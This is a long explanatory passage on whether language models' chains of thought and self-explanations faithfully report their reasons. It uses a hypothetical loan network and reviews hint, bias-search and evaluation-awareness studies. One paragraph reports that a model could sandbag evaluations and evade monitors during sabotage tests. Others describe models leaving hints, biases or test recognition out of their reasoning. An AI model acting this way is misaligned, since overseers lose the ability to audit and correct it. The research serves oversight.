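Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions. All the hints for a given question pointed to the same wrong answer. The table covers the 10,276 cases where a model switched to the hinted answer. It leaves out a sixth hint, which only reordered the options and rarely had an effect.

| What the hint claimed | Switches | Naming rate, strict judge (per cent) | Naming rate, lenient method (per cent) |
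|---|---|---|---|
| The model had given this answer before | 650 | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believed it | 2,034 | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| The question's metadata listed it as correct | 1,531 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automated grader expected it | 2,829 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| It came from unauthorised access to the answers | 3,232 | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The strict judge, Claude Sonnet 4, counted a hint as named only if the chain of thought relied on it to reach the answer. The lenient method first searched for telltale phrases, such as "the professor said", and accepted any match. It passed the remaining chains of thought to three other language models.

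The two methods differ most for the professor. Many chains seem to mention the professor's opinion without presenting it as a reason for the answer. A reader of such a chain would learn that the model had noticed the opinion, but not that the opinion had changed its answer. The strict figure is better for a report on the causes of a decision.

The models' outputs mentioned hints that involved breaking rules more often than hints that applied social pressure. This is a problem for an auditor of the loan network, because a user's suggestion is much more like the professor's opinion than a stolen answer key.

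Under the strict judge, the naming rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model uses for each token explained only 7 per cent of the variation between models. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8 per cent, nearly twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young gives three possible reasons for the difference: more explicit hints, a judge that used a broader definition of naming, and changes to the model since the earlier test. A naming rate is therefore useful for comparing models or hints within one study, but it isn't a fixed property of a model.

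Young also searched the chains of thought and the final answers separately for keywords. On average, about 87.5 per cent of the chains mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0 and 0.0 per cent. Keyword searches are a crude measure, but the gap is large enough to show that an auditor who sees only the final answer gets a much less complete report.

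OpenAI has found that its latest public model is harder to monitor in this way. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that Astra can control its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes the model card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, roughly how well an observer can detect what a model is doing. When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes escaped detection during sabotage tasks.

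These findings come mostly from tests where OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring. They show what Astra can leave out, but not how often it does so in ordinary use. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and found it less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. OpenAI still concludes that auditors need methods that don't rely on the chain of thought.

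### When the model needs to write out its reasoning

The hints in these tests are so simple that a model can use them without writing anything down. Emmons and colleagues (2025) argued that this makes chains of thought look less complete than they are when a model needs the reasoning to reach its answer. In those cases, they argued, the important steps have to appear in the text, whereas a model can leave out steps that only justify an answer it would have given anyway. They tested this on Google's Gemini models with hints that required a calculation. The models rarely followed these hints, and when they did, they wrote out the calculation.

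*CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot, 2026) repeated the experiment on 11 models from six families. It compared how often each model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint with how often it gave that answer when there was no hint. With simple hints, the first rate was higher for every model, by between 3 percentage points and 38, for GPT-5.5. With harder hints, the difference was never more than 5 points. One of these hints assigned numbers to the letters of the alphabet and gave a sum whose result pointed to a wrong option. The difference may partly be smaller because the models couldn't work out the harder hints or didn't bother to, which isn't evidence of how openly they would have used them.

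METR avoided this problem by choosing only clues that a model could reliably solve and strongly encouraging the model to use them. It paired the clues with mathematics problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts, and required a number as the answer instead of a choice from four options, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. METR also measured how often the model could solve each clue without writing out any reasoning. In 21,272 runs with clues that required written reasoning, it found only three where a model plausibly neither showed its main steps nor acknowledged the clue.

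However, this is a weaker standard than naming the clue. In METR's invented example, the clue reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that it was told in a dream to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. This passes because the steps are there, even though the model gives a false source for them. When METR required models to acknowledge the clue, the models didn't do so reliably, even with the complex clues.

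The weaker standard may be enough for a monitor. METR gave another model, OpenAI's o3, the problem, the chain of thought and the answer, but not the clue. o3 correctly flagged 99.3 per cent of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of those that didn't. The two sets of runs used different problems and prompts, which may have made them easier to tell apart. An auditor who wants to know why the network refused a loan needs the stronger standard, because a correct calculation doesn't reveal who suggested it.

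Many of the influences an auditor looks for also require no written reasoning. METR's examples of behaviour that a chain of thought may not reveal include taking protected characteristics into account when reviewing a CV. The loan network can mark down applicants from a particular postcode as easily as a model can follow a professor's suggestion. But to plan how to mislead the lender over several months, the network would probably have to reason in writing.

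The boundary also varies between models. In Dhoot's tests, most models needed to write out their work to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. More capable models may therefore be able to leave out steps that earlier ones had to write down. So far, models often write out more than they need to. When they followed one of the harder hints, they failed to mention it less than 30 per cent of the time, even if they could have solved it without writing. Dhoot warns that models could stop doing this if developers trained them to get past monitors.

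A model that leaves out a hint once may also mention it another time. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that many of these failures show that a chain is incomplete rather than misleading. When the researchers sampled more chains, the probability that at least one named the hint rose to as much as 90 per cent in some settings. If each chain named it with probability q, independently of the others, the probability for n chains would be

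1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 0.25, eight chains are enough to reach 90 per cent. But if the network never mentions postcodes, q is zero and more samples won't help. The combined chains will also contain more reasons that played no part, so the auditor should treat each reason as a hypothesis to test.

### Searching for factors nobody planted

Planting a factor lets us measure how complete the reports are for similar factors, but an auditor mainly wants to find factors that were already there. One way to detect an omission is to look for answers that can't all be right. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to contradictory questions and justify it with different reasoning each time. If the loan network ranks A above B when A comes first, and B above A when B comes first, the order must have influenced the ranking, so a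 report that mentions only income and credit history is incomplete.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for specific factors. They tested seven models on hiring, university admissions and 2,500 synthetic loan applications. They sorted the loan applications into ten groups by similarity and gave three from each to a language model, which suggested attributes that might affect a decision. For each attribute, a language model then wrote two versions of an application, one with more of the attribute and one with less. A judge removed 42 per cent of the suggested attributes because the two versions also differed in other ways.

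The model under test decided on both versions. Let b be the number of pairs where it approved only the version with more of the attribute, and c the number where it approved only the other one. If the attribute has no effect, b and c should be about equal. McNemar's test measures the imbalance with

(b − c)² / (b + c)

Suppose b = 180 and c = 120 out of 2,500 pairs. The approval rates differ by 60/2,500, or 2.4 percentage points, and the formula gives 3,600/300 = 12. Chance alone would produce an imbalance at least this large in about one of every 1,900 tests.

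Testing more attributes makes it more likely that one will appear significant by chance, so Arcuschin and colleagues divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of attributes. Our result passes with 50 attributes, where the threshold is one in 1,000, but fails with 200, where it is one in 4,000. A longer list can include a factor that a shorter one would have missed, but it also makes small effects harder to detect.

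Finally, the researchers checked the reasoning in the pairs with different decisions. They dropped an attribute if the model cited it as a reason in more than 30 per cent of them. The remaining attributes affected decisions, but the models mostly didn't cite them.

In the loan task, five of the seven models favoured women. The two Gemma 3 models approved applications that suggested good English 3.5 and 4.8 percentage points more often, and also favoured a formal tone. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the cases where it changed the decision. These models date from 2025 and the effects are small, but for a lender that handles 100,000 applications, a 3.7-point difference amounts to about 3,700 decisions.

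To find out how much the search misses, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour certain attributes without mentioning this in its reasoning. The search found 34 of the 40 biases. It had suggested the relevant attributes for the other six, but missed these biases because the model used related terms in its ordinary financial reasoning and the check wrongly counted those terms as citing the attribute.

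The search can still miss real biases, because it can only test attributes that someone or something has suggested. When it does find a cause, such as good English, it doesn't show whether the model has any belief about it.

### Recognising a test without mentioning it

Some omissions concern the model's view of its situation, such as whether it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. Developers usually measure this recognition by counting how often the model's reasoning mentions a test, but a low count can mean either that the model rarely recognises tests or that it rarely mentions the ones it recognises.

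*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites UK AI Security Institute results in which Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested in 11.0 per cent of interactions and its successor, Opus 4.6, in only 2.3 per cent. When the institute asked the models afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 per cent of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 per cent. The newer model mentioned tests less often even though it was better at recognising them when asked. But the question itself may have prompted some of this recognition, so the figures don't show what either model had recognised beforehand.

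Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to signal when it recognised a test. They first trained it on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add the symbol § to their answers when they believe someone is testing them. After this, the model also discussed tests at length in its reasoning. They had another model remove these passages from examples, then trained Qwen to prefer the edited versions.

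When told that it belonged to the invented family, the model added the symbol to 99.7 per cent of its answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and to 14.8 per cent of its answers to messages from real users. It added the symbol to 5.0 per cent of its answers to a set of harmful requests. This rose to 94.3 per cent when the researchers told it that it was being evaluated and fell to zero when they told it that it wasn't. Whether the model adds the symbol therefore depends on what it takes its situation to be, and not only on the format of the question.

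The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from the model's activations, using probes, the Jacobian lens and Activation Oracles. All three were built on the original Qwen model, so none could have learned what the symbol meant. The table shows how well the best variant of each method separated cases with the symbol from cases without it, using activations from just before the model began to reason. A score of 0.5 is chance.

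| Method | Variants tried | Median score over four datasets | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | 10 | 0.661 | 0.51 and 0.85 |
| Jacobian lens | 22 | 0.717 | 0.52 and 0.82 |
| Activation Oracle | 18 | 0.632 | 0.52 and 0.72 |

Even these scores are inflated, because picking the best of many variants on the same data favours lucky ones. On one of the four datasets, every question began with "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicted the symbol with a score of 0.973. A method could score well on that dataset by detecting the wording rather than the recognition of a test.

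The low scores may be partly due to timing, since the model might recognise a test only once it starts to reason, but readings from later in the reasoning were mostly no better. The symbol is also an imperfect label. It was closely linked to questions that look like exam questions but not to requests that seem designed to trick the model. In tasks with tools, the model rarely used the symbol even when told that it was being evaluated.

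Exam questions are easy to recognise, though, and methods that can't reliably detect when a model has recognised one are unlikely to do better when its suspicion is subtler. Donnelly and colleagues didn't test natural language autoencoders, which produced the earlier estimates of how often Claude suspects it is being tested. Testing them on a model with known labels would be a good check.

### Estimating what every list missed

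Even together, the searches may miss some factors. We can estimate how many by comparing two lists. Suppose two auditors independently investigate the loan network and use interventions to confirm each factor they find. One finds 12 factors and the other 10, with 6 in common.

The second auditor found 6 of the first auditor's 12 factors, or half. If the second auditor was as likely to find any other factor as one on the first list, those 10 factors should be about half of the total. In general, with lists of n₁ and n₂ factors and m in common, the estimate is

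N ≈ n₁n₂ / m = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

The auditors saw 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different factors, so they probably missed about four. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release a first catch, then check what proportion of a second catch is marked.

With lists this short, the estimate is rough. If the overlap were five, the estimated total would be 24 factors, of which the auditors had seen 17 and missed seven. If it were seven, the total would be about 17, of which they had seen 15 and missed about two. The auditors also have to agree on what counts as the same factor. If they fail to match "postcode" on one list with "neighbourhood" on the other, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high. Redundant causes, such as two records of one default, should count as a single factor.

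The more serious problem is that the lists are rarely independent. Two auditors with similar training will both think of income and gender, and both overlook the hour at which the application arrived. Let pᵢ be the probability that the first auditor finds factor i, and rᵢ the probability for the second. If p̄ and r̄ are the averages over all N factors, the estimate will come out at about

N / (1 + cov(p, r) / (p̄ r̄))

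where cov(p, r) is the covariance, which is positive when the factors that are easy for one auditor also tend to be easy for the other. The estimate is then too low.

The error can be large. Suppose there are 40 factors. Each auditor has an 80 per cent chance of finding each of the 15 obvious ones, but only an 8 per cent chance of finding each of the 25 obscure ones. On average, each list will contain 12 obvious factors and 2 obscure ones, and about 9.8 factors will be on both lists. The estimate is 14 × 14 / 9.8 = 20, which is half the real number. Together, the auditors will have found about 18 factors and will conclude that they missed about two, when they missed about 22.

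This happens even if the auditors never speak to each other, as long as they find the same things easy to spot. Two language models trained on similar text probably share many blind spots, and two runs of one model share even more. When Arcuschin and colleagues repeated their loan search five times on Gemma 3 12B, they found a gender bias every time and an effect of good English in four of the five runs. This consistency is some evidence that the search is reliable, but an attribute that the suggesting model would never propose will be missing from all five runs, so comparing them cannot reveal it.

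It is better to make the lists in different ways. One could come from loan officers who know what usually affects a decision, and another from deleting parts of real applications and seeing which deletions change the result. The second method doesn't depend on anyone thinking of a factor. But both lists should cover the same range of factors. If one covers only the applicant and the other only the user, they will have almost nothing in common, and the estimate will be far too high.

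Planted factors can also serve as one of the lists, like the marked fish. Suppose we plant ten factors in a copy of the loan network, and an auditor who doesn't know about them finds seven. If the auditor also finds 14 factors that were already there, there should be about 14/0.7 = 20 in total, so about six are missing. Here too the estimate will be too low if the planted factors are easier to find than the natural ones, so the planted factors should be about as hard to find as the ones we are afraid of missing.

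## Checking for invented reasons

Suppose the loan network's report on a refusal gives four reasons: a low income, a short credit history, one record of the earlier default, and an unstable job. All four would seem plausible to a loan officer. But if we give the applicant a stable job and the network refuses just as often, job stability played no part in the decision, and that reason was invented.

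A network can invent a reason without lying. To lie about the refusal, it would have to represent the real reason and give a different one to mislead us. But it can cite job stability simply because lenders often care about it, without access to the real reason. Training a network to be honest may discourage lies, but even an honest network can't report a reason it has no access to.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

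Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind here, because the judge will believe it.

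We can't test faithfulness by asking people to rate explanations, since anyone who knew how the model reached its output wouldn't need an explanation. Checking whether explanations help users make better decisions doesn't work either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the answers with highlighted content words and make better decisions, even though the highlighted words played no part in producing the answers.

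*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between plausibility and faithfulness across several models, though it notes that the sample was small. Even a strong correlation would only show that models with more convincing explanations tend to have more faithful ones, which wouldn't help us decide whether job stability belongs in this report.

### Invented reasons in people

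In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people often explain their own behaviour by guessing. In one experiment, they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

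In another, more direct test for invented reasons, 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk woman accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib, but this made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the extract. Yet 86 per cent of those who had read the description said it had increased the emotional impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted much the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people judge which causes would be plausible instead of observing what caused their response. Judging by plausibility gives the right answer whenever the real cause is also plausible.

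In Johansson, Hall and colleagues' *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs and chose the more attractive face in each. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13 per cent of the 354 swaps at once, and no more than 26 per cent even counting those they reported afterwards. When they missed a swap, they explained the choice with as much confidence, detail and feeling as their real ones. Some of their reasons couldn't have been real, as when someone who had chosen a blonde woman said they liked her dark hair. Other reasons fitted only the face they had originally chosen, so the real choice still influenced what they said to some extent.

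There are several objections to generalizing from these experiments. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they looked for situations in which people would be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports. Critics complained that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and that some of their statistical tests were unsuitable. A reanalysis of one related experiment found that participants had some access to their reasons. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stockings experiment are mistaken about what introspection is supposed to reveal. For example, a shopper might know that one pair struck her as the best without knowing that its position was the cause.

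Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews after the photograph experiment ruled out the possibility that participants had noticed the swaps but were afraid to say so. A better objection is that although the experiment shows people can explain a choice they never made, they may not invent their reasons for the choices they do make.

None of this shows how often a language model invents reasons. But researchers can adapt the experiments for a model, and they can give it the same decision hundreds of times, changing one detail at a time.

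### How a model adds two numbers

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates 36 + 59 and found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, using features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to activate a feature for a sum near 92. The other works out the last digit, using features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 to activate a feature for a sum ending in 5. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95, so the two results together are enough to give the right answer.

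When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described the method taught in schools. It said it added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But the features behind its answer in that conversation were the ones the researchers had already found, and the researchers saw no sign of a carrying step.

Claude's explanation correctly proves that the answer is 95, but it does not accurately describe what happened inside the model. The question may be partly at fault, because "How did you get that?" can be a request for a proof.

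Training on human text makes this kind of mistake likely. A model learns to add because correct sums improve its predictions of the training text, whatever method it uses to get them. It learns to explain addition from text in which people describe the school method. This training doesn't require the explanation to match the method the model uses. Similarly, a network trained on thousands of explanations for refused loans could write a convincing one without drawing on its own reasons for refusing this loan.

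An intervention confirmed that Claude uses the last-digit path. The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active when Claude predicts the year in a citation to volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960, which is 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, Claude predicted 1998 instead.

Other models also seem to add in ways unlike the school method. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as a helix and add by manipulating it. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) reports that models look only one digit ahead for a carry. In 445 + 356 = 801, for example, the tens add up to 9, so the first digit depends on a carry from the ones, and such a model can easily get it wrong. Someone using the school method starts with the ones, so they know about the carry before reaching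 the hundreds. The tracing captured only part of what Claude computes, so it can't completely rule out a carrying step, but the evidence from other models makes one less likely.

### Removing the stated reason

The most direct test of a stated reason is to remove it and see whether the output changes, as in the example of the unstable job. This test can reject a real reason if another factor is enough to produce the same output, as with the two records of the default. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such tests often rely on the assumption that each part of the input contributes independently of the others. A tester should also remove similar items together, and check the output when only the stated reasons remain.

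The test can also accept an invented reason if the edit changes something besides the stated reason. If we delete the applicant's job history, the network may change its decision because the form looks incomplete. Replacing an unstable job with a stable one is better than leaving the field blank.

Goals are harder to remove because they aren't written on the form. Suppose the network reports that it refused in order to protect the lender from losses. We could tell it that a guarantor will cover any loss. If the report is right and the network believes us, it should now refuse less often.

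A network may pass these checks with one type of explanation and fail with another. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) applied similar checks to three types, including lists of important words and versions of the text with those words blanked out. Faithfulness depended on the type of explanation, the model and the task.

### Comparing stated and measured importance

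In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) compared, over many questions, the reasons models gave with what affected their answers. In one example, GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman for a nursing job, and picked the woman 74 per cent of the time. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it picked the other candidate, now the woman, 70 per cent of the time. It gave age, skills and personal traits as reasons, but never gender.

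For each piece of information in a question, they had GPT-4o write versions that changed or removed it, and the model under test answered each version 50 times. They measured the effect of a change as the Kullback–Leibler divergence

D = Σ P′(y) · log [P′(y) / P(y)]

where P(y) is the probability of answer y to the original question and P′(y) is its probability after the change. D is zero if the probabilities stay the same and increases as they move apart. When there were several changed versions, they averaged D over them. The stated importance is the proportion of explanations that give the information as a reason.

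The table has results for two questions. The first is which of two volunteers at a bake sale, a rich man or a man with a low income, is "generally incompetent", with "undetermined" allowed as an answer. The second is about the long-term treatment of a young woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice.

| Model and question | Information | Measured effect | Explanations that cite it (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
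| GPT-4o, bake sale | What each man was doing | 0.03 | 100 |
| GPT-4o, bake sale | How wealthy each man was | 0.64 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, medical | Vital signs | 0.07 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, medical | Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, medical | Mental state on arrival | 0.32 | 0 |

The men's wealth had a large effect on GPT-4o's answers, but the model never cited it. Instead, it always cited what the men were doing, which had practically no effect. It nearly always answered "undetermined" and explained that the descriptions were ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the men's wealth, it often chose the man who had asked for help, although the descriptions were no less ambiguous. Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training had taught the model to avoid such judgements about social groups. In the medical example, Claude's stated reasons had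 some effect on its answers, so it exaggerated their influence rather than inventing them.

The overall score is the correlation between measured and stated importance. It ranged from 0.56 to 0.75 for three models on questions about social bias, and from 0.30 to 0.50 on medical questions. The scores are imprecise because there were only 30 questions of each kind. For instance, GPT-4o's score of 0.56 on social bias has a 90 per cent interval from 0.24 to 0.86. All three models are from 2024 or earlier.

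A high correlation can hide a serious mistake. GPT-3.5 had a correlation of 0.72 on the bake sale question, but only 2 per cent of its explanations cited the men's wealth, which had an effect of 0.28. The method also changes one piece of information at a time, so it can misjudge information that overlaps, such as the two records of the default.

### Asking about factors that had no effect

A tester can also ask the network about factors known to have had no effect and count how often it says they mattered. Nisbett and Wilson describe an early example, a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier. Participants had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at the same time. When they were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and they typically thought of making a pendulum within 45 seconds. Some had earlier seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint that didn't help anyone. All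 of these participants said the twirling had helped them and denied that the swinging cord had.

Suppose we ask the loan network about 200 factors that we have found to have no effect, and its answers list 30 of them as influences on its decisions. Its false positive rate is 15 per cent. We then ask about 200 factors whose effects we don't know, and its answers list 60 as influences. If hardly any of these factors had an effect, we would expect about 30 false positives, so up to half of the 60 may be invented.

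This estimate is valid only if the two sets of factors are similar. The network can easily deny that a bankruptcy affected its decision if the application doesn't mention one, so such questions will make it look more reliable than it is. The best factors for the test appear in the application and sound like plausible reasons, but have no effect on the decision.

The test also needs some factors with a real effect, since a network that always answers "no" would never give a false confirmation. Even then, the total number of confirmations can be misleading. Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise word pairs such as "ocean-moon", which made them more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. When asked, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected their answers. But for some answers nobody reported an influence, and for others the number of students who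 reported one was more than twice the number the pairs had probably influenced.

### Comparing the network with an outside observer

A correct report may be only a guess from the input, as Li's example of "Paris is the capital of" showed. We can check for this by asking a person or another model for the likely reasons behind the same decision.

If the network and the observer give the same wrong reasons, both are probably guessing, like the two groups of students who read the Updike extract. The comparison is most informative when nobody would guess the real reason. If the network reports that reason and the observer doesn't, the network's report probably draws on something other than the input. That could just be reasoning the network has already written out, so the observer should see this text too.

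### Whether explanations help predict behaviour

If an explanation contains a model's real reasons, it should help us predict what the model will do in similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered questions such as whether a certain patient has heart disease, and explained its answers. Five other models then predicted its answer to a similar case from the same data, in which typically one or two details were different. They did this once without the explanation and once with it. If A₀ and A₁ are the proportions of correct predictions without and with the explanation, the gain is

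(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

For example, if accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.80, the gain is 0.10/0.30, so the explanation removed a third of the errors. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11.0 per cent for the worst model to 36.5 per cent for the best. No explanation could raise the gain to 100 per cent, because models sometimes change their answers at random. For Qwen3-32B, the gain was 35.6 per cent out of a possible 77.8 per cent.

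Mayne and colleagues also replaced each model's explanations with those of models from other families that had given the same answer. This lowered the gain by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the family. They take the difference as evidence that models have privileged access to their reasons. But the outside explanations still provided 88 to 95 per cent of the gain, so another model could have written most of what makes these explanations useful for prediction.

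In about 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one of these, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve and kill the men, so the stated principle can't have been the whole reason for its original choice.

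*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that explanations help both people and models predict another model's answers. Explanations raised a weaker judge model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average, but a stronger one's by only about 15, because the stronger judge already predicted well without them. The benefit also depended on how the researchers had altered the questions.

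An invented reason can also improve predictions if it tends to occur with a real one. People with unstable jobs often have low incomes, so a report that cites job instability would help an observer predict many of the loan network's refusals, even if the real reason is low income. To expose the invented reason, we need cases where only one of the two is present, such as well-paid temporary workers.

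### Scoring the loan report

Each of these tests measures faithfulness indirectly and makes its own assumptions, so conclusions about faithfulness can vary, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes. As a simple example, the table scores the loan report, with its four reasons, by the effects measured earlier. Removing the user's suggestion lowered the probability of refusal by 0.20, removing the postcode lowered it by 0.06, and changing the job had no effect.

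| Inclusion criterion | Factors that belong in the report | Of these, in the report | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single removals, threshold 0.10 | 3 | 2 | 2/4 | 2/3 |
| Shapley values for the two records, threshold 0.10 | 5 | 3 | 3/4 | 3/5 |
| Both records as one factor, threshold 0.10 | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Single removals, threshold 0.05 | 4 | 2 | 2/4 | 2/4 |

When factors are removed one at a time and the threshold is 0.10, the report should include low income, the user's suggestion and the short credit history. It omits the user's suggestion, and the default it cites counts as an invented reason. Shapley values give each of the two records of the default an effect of 0.15, so the report should include both. The default is then a correct reason, but the report omits the other record and the user's suggestion. Job stability is an invented reason under every criterion.

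The criterion can also affect which of two reports is better. Suppose another report gives only the low income and the short credit history. With single removals at 0.10, it has the same recall as the longer report and perfect precision, so it is better. If we treat the two records as one factor, its precision is still perfect, but its recall is only 2/4, compared with 3/4 for the longer report. Researchers should therefore choose the criterion before they see any reports, or they may choose whichever one favours the report they like.

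### Balancing the two errors

If we require a network to give ten reasons when it had four, it will invent at least six. Asking for everything that might have mattered reduces omissions but encourages invention. Allowing the network to answer "I don't know" discourages invention, but it may then leave out reasons it could have reported correctly.

The right balance depends on the cost of each error. Let a be the cost of including an invented reason, b the cost of omitting a real one, and p the probability that a possible reason is real. Including it has an expected cost of (1 − p)a, and leaving it out has an expected cost of pb. Including it is therefore better when

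p > a / (a + b)

If an auditor will test every reason, including an invented one does little harm, but omitting a real one could hide discrimination. If an omission is nine times as harmful as an invented reason, the auditor should include every reason with a probability above 0.1 of being real. In a letter to the applicant, an invented reason is worse than an omission, because an applicant wrongly told that an unstable job was to blame might change jobs for nothing. If an invented reason is four times as harmful, the letter should include only reasons with a probability above 0.8.

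Suppose there are seven possible reasons, with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.40, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05.

| Report | Reasons included | Expected number invented | Expected number omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the auditor (above 0.1) | 6 | 2.60 | 0.05 |
| For the applicant (above 0.8) | 2 | 0.15 | 1.60 |

These figures depend on sensible probabilities. The network's own statements of confidence may be useless for this, as they were with some activation readers. It is better to estimate the probabilities from how often the network's answers about similar factors have passed a removal test.

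The trade-off also applies only while the evidence stays the same. If the auditor tests all six reasons and keeps those that pass, the list should contain far fewer invented reasons and omit hardly any more real ones. The bank could then base its letter on this list instead of asking the network for a short one.

Some reasons can't be tested in time, and the harm from a mistake may differ from one reason to another. Omitting the postcode from the letter could prevent the applicant from challenging illegal discrimination. If that is 19 times as harmful as wrongly including it, the cut-off for the postcode is 1/20, or 5 per cent. A 10 per cent chance that it influenced the refusal is then enough to mention it, with a note that nobody has confirmed it.
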